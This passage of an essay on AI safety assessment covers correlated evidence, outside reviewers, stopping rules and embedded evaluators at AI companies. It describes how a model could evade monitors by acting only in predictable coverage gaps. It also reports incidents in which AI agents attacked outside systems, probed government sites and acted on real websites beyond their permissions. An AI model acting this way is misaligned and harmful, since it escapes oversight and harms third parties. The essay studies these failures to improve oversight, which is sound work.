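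Anthropic's argument about monitoring has a similar weakness. Anthropic argues that a model trying to cause harm would probably make many attempts, many of them where monitors could see, and that the monitors would catch at least one. If monitors catch any given attempt 10% of the time, thirty attempts give them a 96% chance of catching one. But that calculation assumes each attempt has an independent chance of being caught. Anthropic says its monitoring has gaps in coverage that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict. A model that acted only in those gaps could make thirty attempts without the monitors catching any.

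The evidence for the first claim can also change quickly. In the September system card, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected and at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Anthropic called this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, and kept the rating at "low". The rating may be right, but the claim should be tested again with every model because so many others depend on it. The same applies to any argument that a model is safe because it lacks some ability. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the model couldn't undermine its own assessment, partly because it had limited reliability on complex tasks, but developers are working hard to remove that limit.

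A structured argument can also leave something out. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* notes that a model could become misaligned after release, for instance through memory it keeps between tasks. Of the companies' risk reports, only Anthropic's on Claude Mythos discussed this explicitly. Mowshowitz doubts that ruling out eight listed dangers is much evidence about unlisted ones, because Anthropic designed its safeguards with those eight in mind. He thinks the list would be better evidence if it had been a held-out test, chosen by someone else after the safeguards were in place.

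### Mapping what depends on what

A more direct remedy for shared assumptions is to list them. Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, which engineers have proposed for safety arguments in other fields. These are diagrams with arrows from each assumption to the results that depend on it, and a probability attached to each arrow. If someone lowers the probability of an assumption, software recalculates the probability of every result that depends on it.

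The invented team could start with a plain table. For its ten studies, it might look like this:

| Assumption | Studies that need it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The model behaves the same when it suspects a test | 7 | Compare its behavior in obviously artificial and highly realistic versions of one situation |
| The AI model that grades answers recognizes deception | 5 | Have people grade 100 of the same transcripts |
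| Results from small models hold for the large one | 4 | Repeat one study at full size |
| The probe responds to deception and not to unusual wording | 2 | Try it on honest answers in the same unusual wording |

The team should usually test the first assumption first because seven studies depend on it, even though it is probably the hardest to test. The table also helps when something breaks. For example, if the grading model turns out to miss a kind of lie, the team can see within minutes which five results to mark as doubtful.

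Researchers have little experience with such maps. Another commenter on the post by Bowkis and colleagues has been building an interface that shows which assumptions and datasets several lines of research share, but hasn't yet found a version they find worth using. The larger difficulty is that a map contains only the assumptions somebody thought of. A third commenter compares this with the formulas banks used to price bundles of loans before 2008. The banks estimated how likely loans were to default together using data from years when house prices had only risen. The links between failures can change suddenly for AI models too. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every study that had assumed this was impossible would fail at the same time.

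Sometimes the missing assumption is very ordinary. Anthropic assumed that its filters against biological weapons were working on its contractors' conversations with its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that a setting meant for internal use had turned off blocking and logging for eleven months, so the logs would have been empty whether or not there was misuse. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it retroactively raised its February rating of the biological risk from "very low" to "low". A map might have helped if it had listed the assumption "the filter is on" and the date somebody last checked it.

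### A group that argues the other side

The people who assemble an assessment have usually spent months with the evidence, so they are likely to miss the assumptions in their own assessment. A company can ask a second group to argue that the model is unsafe, or that nobody has shown it to be safe. Anthropic did something close to this with an early risk report. Its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR both saw additional evidence and wrote their own reviews. Both agreed with the report's assessment of the level of risk but questioned some of its arguments, and Anthropic says the work led it to substantially revise its account of the dangers.

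METR went further in its later *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR agreed partly because of its own tests and partly because the model had been public for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. That public record is reasonable evidence for a review published in May, but it would not have existed when Anthropic had to decide whether to release the model, which is when an opposing group is most useful.

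Like any second checker, opponents can share the writers' blind spots. A model is an even weaker opponent when the assessment is about itself. Anthropic includes a review by Claude in its reports, and Mowshowitz considers Claude's criticism about training toward the tests fair. But if Claude had a hidden flaw, its own review would be the least likely place to find a warning.

A team can test its opposing group before relying on it. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposed giving safety researchers faulty outputs, or a faulty model, without telling them, because people who miss simple flaws will probably miss complicated ones. Its author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its original form, and points to a similar study in which several teams examined a model that somebody had tampered with. The invented team could run a modest version, using a mock assessment built from sound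 studies that share one false assumption. If the opposing group criticizes the individual studies but never mentions the assumption, it needs different members.

### Condensing many studies into a few

Relying on fewer studies leaves fewer connections between them to get wrong, and a single decisive experiment needs no combining. The simplest way to reduce the number is to have an agent pick the most important papers, but then the assessment depends on the agent's choice, which may be as hard to check as the papers.

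Bowkis and colleagues propose a more ambitious method called "compactification". From time to time, an agent would produce a few new studies meant to capture the findings of a large body of research. A second agent would see only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original work. Its accuracy would serve as a score for how well the new studies captured the original findings, and developers could train agents to raise that score.

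The invented team would spend far less time checking six condensed studies than reviewing all 720 reports. Full reviews of the reports, at half a day each, would take 360 person-days. Each condensed study could get a full review, a rewrite from the description and a new test of the claim in about six person-days, for a total of 36.

The method's weakness is that its score measures agreement with the original research, even if that research is wrong. If all 720 reports assume that the model can't recognize a test, six studies that repeat the assumption will predict the reports' conclusions very well, and the risk in the earlier example will stay at 2.5%. Nobody appears to have tried the method on a real body of alignment research yet. If the team tries it, it should reserve some of the new studies for testing the assumptions at the top of its map, even though those studies may lower the score.

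### How developers reach a verdict now

Anthropic's practice is the easiest to follow because it publishes more of its reasoning than most developers. It tests several versions of each model during training and draws on automated tests, experiments on how much the model helps people, attacks by outside experts and assessments by other organizations. In the system card for each release, it explains whether the new model changes the latest risk report, which covers all the company's models. By contrast, Redwood Research found no substantive analysis of the risk of losing control in Google DeepMind's system card for Gemini 3.1.

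The verdicts are only a few words long. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) called the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected another system card because its summary said "low" where the detailed section said "very low". Mowshowitz remarks that the terms seem to have no strict definition, so one careful reader could take "low" to mean 0.02% and another 2.5%. A number would also be a guess, but people could argue about it and later compare it with what happened.

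Verdicts can also depend on earlier verdicts. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 supported its conclusion partly by comparing the model with Fable 5, which the company had rated as very low risk. Within weeks, Anthropic had raised its general risk rating to "low". Comparison with an earlier model saves a lot of work, but it adds another shared assumption that the map should include.

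As models become too capable for the tests to measure, staff opinion becomes more important. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in its August report than in earlier ones because the most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". In February, Anthropic had already relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. The survey was about capability, not alignment, but an alignment team could easily repeat its faults.

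The key question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. As METR points out, somebody who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as somebody who thought it was zero. Five of the 16 respondents at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them had never answered the question directly. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure, but following up only with people who gave the worrying answer can bias the result. The survey's title and wording also made the expected answer easier to guess.

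METR recommends a larger survey with neutral wording that either includes an option such as "below 1%" or lets respondents enter any percentage. Those changes would help, but surveying more colleagues adds less if their errors are correlated. If the errors of n people have an average correlation r, their average opinion is as reliable as that of n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent people. With a correlation of 0.3, sixteen employees are equivalent to about 2.9 independent people, and 1,600 employees to about 3.3. Asking a few people who have never worked at the company may add more than asking the rest of the staff.

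### Who writes the assessment and who can reject it

One named person should write the assessment, someone who neither trained the model nor has a launch date to meet. Agents can collect the evidence, draft the map and search for studies that support the opposite conclusion. They shouldn't decide which studies count or how strongly they depend on one another, because in the worked example that decision changed the answer by a factor of a hundred. The opposing group should receive the same evidence as the writer, early enough to ask for a new experiment.

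A third party should have the power to reject the assessment, for the same reasons that the team separates the owner, checker and decision-maker of a single study. It needs to be able to do so either because the model looks unsafe or because the argument doesn't show that the model is safe. METR's review is an example of the second, since METR accepted the conclusion but found the case for it inadequate. A company under pressure will be tempted to treat a review like that as approval.

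Existing arrangements only partly provide such a power. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has sections on the selection, timing and access of outside reviewers. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, may request an outside review of a risk report, but according to Mowshowitz it had not done so for the August report. METR could criticize the February report but could not block anything, and Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review. Anthropic didn't veto or redact the review, and METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

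Whoever has the power to decide should set the acceptable risk before seeing the results. If the hypothetical team's limit is 1%, the model passes when the ten studies count as independent and fails when they share one doubtful assumption. Because the limit is already in writing, the manager who wants to release the model has to argue that the assumption is sound, which the team can test.

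## Reporting failures, stopping work and letting outsiders inspect

A written limit on risk sets out what a company should do when an assessment comes out badly. Many failures turn up earlier, during routine work, when someone notices something odd in a log and has to decide whether to report it. Clinical laboratories have routines for this, but OpenAI and Anthropic had to work out much of theirs under pressure in 2026.

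### When a control sample reads wrong

Suppose a potassium control that read correctly at 8 a.m. reads far too high at noon. The technologist stops reporting potassium and looks for the fault, which might be a new lot of reagent. US federal rules also require the laboratory to evaluate every patient's result since the last good control, because the fault could have begun at any time since then. She retests stored samples, and if a new reading differs enough to matter, the laboratory sends the doctor a corrected report and keeps both versions.

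The person handling a failure writes down what happened, which results it affected and what she did about it. ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, requires a laboratory to decide in advance who handles such failures and who may authorize restarting work. Staff also record small deviations, such as a refrigerator that was slightly too warm overnight. One warm night means little, but six in a month probably mean the refrigerator is failing.

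Laboratories also take proficiency tests, in which an outside program sends them samples whose contents it knows. For most regulated tests in the US, a laboratory receives five samples in each of three rounds a year and must get at least four right per round. Staff must treat the samples like patients' samples and may not compare answers with another laboratory. These tests catch gross failures more reliably than moderate ones. A laboratory that is wrong on 30% of samples passes about 53% of its rounds.

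There is less evidence than one might expect that these routines reduce errors, partly because the law applies to nearly every laboratory, leaving few for comparison. In one discouraging early study of proficiency testing, *Crisis in Drug Testing* (1985), Hansen, Caudill and Boone sent disguised urine samples to 13 laboratories that served methadone clinics. The share of cocaine-containing samples that a laboratory missed ranged from none to all. The laboratories did better on samples they knew to be tests, which suggests that open testing measures how well a laboratory can perform when it tries.

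Reports of near misses, or faults caught before they did harm, are even harder to evaluate. *A Review and Critique of Academic Lab Safety Research* (Ménard and Trant, 2020) found little good research on safety in university laboratories and signs that many accidents go unreported. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) found that better-led hospital nursing units reported more medication errors, apparently because their nurses were less afraid to speak up.

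If a manager asks for fewer reports, staff can easily comply by leaving deviations unreported. The team can check for this by comparing the reports with what its audits find. If staff report 5 of 20 deviations one quarter and 12 of 15 the next, reports have more than doubled even though there were fewer deviations.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Its largest run was still on hold in mid-August, according to *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. Work with OpenAI's new Astra model, or any stronger model, also had to wait until staff had moved that work to stricter security.

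OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Classifiers check the models' internal activity and send anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which should raise an alarm within 30 minutes. The most serious alarms go directly to the safety, security and research teams. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the monitored work.

That settles who hears about a problem, but not who has the power to act on it. OpenAI says that people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. An engineer who gets an alarm at night needs to know whether she is authorized to make those decisions.

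A later restriction shows that a partial stop may slow a company down very little. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reports that computing for one class of models fell by 59.2%, and that other models took up about 85% of what was freed. For every 100 units the restricted class had been using, total computing therefore fell by only about 9. This may have been sensible, since the researchers kept working while using the riskier models less. But it wouldn't help a team that had stopped because it couldn't keep up with its checking. If 8 of the invented team's 12 daily reports came from the restricted model, the same shift would leave it with 11.3 reports a day, still more than its reviewers can read.

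Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI paused training again in late September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer. The pause came soon after the disclosure but weeks or months after the incidents. Transluce, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported a detail of one incident that OpenAI had not confirmed.

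Disclosure had already been a problem that month. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that evidence emerged of another incident, on a German wiki, which OpenAI had not disclosed. OpenAI then confirmed the incident and promised a disclosure framework within weeks. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the EU code the company had signed sets reporting deadlines, but none for this kind of event. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting of incidents in which AI systems subvert controls, perhaps publishing only totals for the industry. Companies might report more if their reports didn't make headlines, but the public would not learn which company had the problem.

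OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, which is better than setting a date. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made a similar point about the summer pause in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, arguing that a laboratory should get enough time to meet a safety bar rather than a fixed delay. But only OpenAI could judge whether it was confident, and a company with impatient investors may become confident sooner. Andrew Freedman, of the safety group Fathom, thought the effort looked genuine but expected its length to depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

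News accounts of these pauses focus on which training stopped and restarted. A clinical laboratory would also have to check its earlier results. If agents could get around the limits of one test, their scores on that test are doubtful, and so are scores from any earlier test with the same setup.

### A two-month delay at Anthropic

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. One case, from July, involved a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune, Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

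Anthropic's restriction applied to a capability instead of a class of models, so its staff couldn't get around it by switching to another model. The drawback is that an evaluation run without the live internet may be weaker evidence of how a model behaves when it has access. The suspension also doesn't settle what to do with results from the months before it.

If the invented team took two months to notice a problem, its agents would deliver about 516 reports in those 43 working days. Reviewing them all in full would take 258 person-days, or more than ten weeks for five reviewers working on nothing else. If somebody noticed the problem within 30 minutes, which is OpenAI's target, at most one or two reports would need another look. That target applies to suspicious activity, and a subtle flaw in a method will take longer to find. Even so, faster detection may save the team more work than an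 extra reviewer would.

### A stopping rule for the invented team

The team could fit its rule on one page:

| Trigger | What stops | Who may stop it | Earlier reports to recheck | What permits a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A control gives the wrong answer | All reports from that test | The release software, automatically | All since the last correct control | Somebody finds the cause, and the controls pass on two new runs |
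| Reviewers catch 4 or fewer of the month's 10 planted errors | New studies, while reviewers keep reading | The test keeper | 59 random reports from that month | Reviewers catch at least 6 of 10 new planted errors |
| An agent acts outside its permissions, or its monitoring was off | Every agent that uses the same model, with a cap on the rest | Anyone on the team | All since somebody last confirmed that the monitoring worked | The monitor catches 30 of 30 staged repeats |

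The threshold in the second row is a compromise between false alarms and missed declines. Reviewers who normally catch 70% of planted errors will catch 4 or fewer of 10 by chance about once in 21 months, which seems tolerable. If their detection rate has dropped to 40%, the rule will trigger in a given month about 63% of the time.

Anyone, including the most junior person, can invoke the third row without proving that something is wrong. A false alarm does this team very little harm because it has 60 unread reports, enough to keep every reviewer busy for six days while the agents are stopped. A team without a backlog would lose more, but a day's lost output is still small compared with ten weeks of rechecking. The cap on other agents stops the work from moving to another model, as it did at OpenAI.

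The team marks all the reports as doubtful on the first day and rechecks them in order of use, starting with any that supported a decision about training or release. If 59 randomly chosen reports from the period turn out to be sound, the team can reasonably skip the rest, except those that important decisions depend on.

A restart needs signatures from the decision-maker and from a checker who didn't work on the repair. Catching all 30 staged repeats of an incident shows only that the monitor probably misses fewer than about 10% of such actions. The repeats should vary, because a monitor tuned to one incident may detect only that incident. As with an owner's refusal, a manager can override these conditions only in writing.

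The rule also needs a log of near misses. A reviewer who notices that an agent tested the wrong model adds one line to the log, even if she caught the error in time. Somebody reads the log each week to look for repeated errors. Managers don't use it to judge people's performance, because reviewers would soon stop adding entries.

### Assessors inside the companies

All of this still leaves the company to judge itself. In the fall of 2026 both companies began to give outsiders a place inside.

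Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR staff were getting "employee-like access". Anthropic wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything behind them, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. So it lets outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic compares these evaluators to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks.

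A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. Apollo Research is studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is examining OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire is analyzing what happens inside models during training. The terms differ a good deal, as a comparison with laboratory inspection makes clear:

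| Arrangement | Access | What outsiders may publish | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| US inspection of clinical laboratories | Any room, record or employee | The regulator can release its list of deficiencies | Its written reply to each deficiency |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk staff | Its own assessments of risks, incidents and practices | Redactions in narrow categories set in advance, but no veto |
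| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports, including what it couldn't assess | Redaction of confidential information, and approval of most evidence from conversations with staff |
| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from one large run | Its own findings | Redaction of confidential information, and requests for delay |
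| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Results for released models only | Choice of staff, further access and redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Findings as the work progresses | Redaction of confidential information, and requests for delay |

METR may comment publicly on Anthropic's redactions and say whether it finds them justified. That is an improvement on its review of the February risk report, whose publication Anthropic could have vetoed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had already included a statement that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether a gap in the evidence matters.

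Transluce's terms contain the most serious restriction. Its staff can test at least one internal model but can't publish the results, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The July incident involved models still in development, so this restriction could keep the public from learning about the models that most concern it. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings, and Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

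*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors also include time to fix problems before publication. This is standard practice for security holes and protects everyone, but when the finding is that a safety test doesn't work, a delay could let the company release a model based on that test.

### The case for them

The main argument is that testing a finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on company procedures that outsiders cannot learn about by questioning the model, such as whether monitors cover every place where staff use a model.

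Outsiders have also published unwelcome findings. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) cites a recent report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its model development. The report alarmed some people in the field and led to calls for regulation.

Inspections of the blood-testing company Theranos also support letting outsiders in, but inspectors with the legal power to look anywhere still needed someone to tell them where to look. *Bad Blood* (2018), by the journalist John Carreyrou, describes how an inspector visited in 2013 without seeing the room that held the company's own unreliable devices. A former employee's complaint helped bring about a federal inspection in 2015, which found a danger to patients. Theranos then voided two years of results from those devices.

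This makes OpenAI's rules on conversations look like a mistake. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews help assessors find their blind spots, and that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but says the program falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

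### Independence and capacity

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written a month before the arrangement began, argues that METR is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to recuse itself, and argues that Anthropic can take away any authority it grants. Anthropic has since given up its veto, which addresses a small part of the criticism. The ties remain, though few people who understand these systems well are free of such ties.

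Funding is a separate problem. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding such work. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. Clinical laboratories also pay for their own inspections, so payment by the inspected company doesn't by itself make an inspection worthless. But a laboratory that dismisses its inspectors can lose the right to test patients, whereas an AI company that ended one of these arrangements would mainly suffer embarrassment. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for mandatory safety frameworks enforced partly by outside auditors, which would remove much of that difference.

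There are also very few assessors. Apollo Research's six people will have about 500 working days over four months. At October's rate of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, the agents of just ninety OpenAI researchers would run for that long in a single day. Much of that running time produces nothing that needs inspection, but the assessors still can't read more than a tiny sample. Apollo Research's plan to test four specific claims is therefore more realistic than a general review would be. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

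Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Six people who spend months inside one company may learn a great deal about it, but their report will be hard to compare with one about a competitor. A proficiency test could partly solve this problem. An outside body could mix the same ten research reports, some with known flaws, into the ordinary work of several companies' review teams and compare how many flaws each team found. Each round would take the invented team about five person-days, and ten reports would be enough to identify only a very weak team. Still, a few rounds a year would give the team its first evidence of whether catching 70% of its own planted errors is good.
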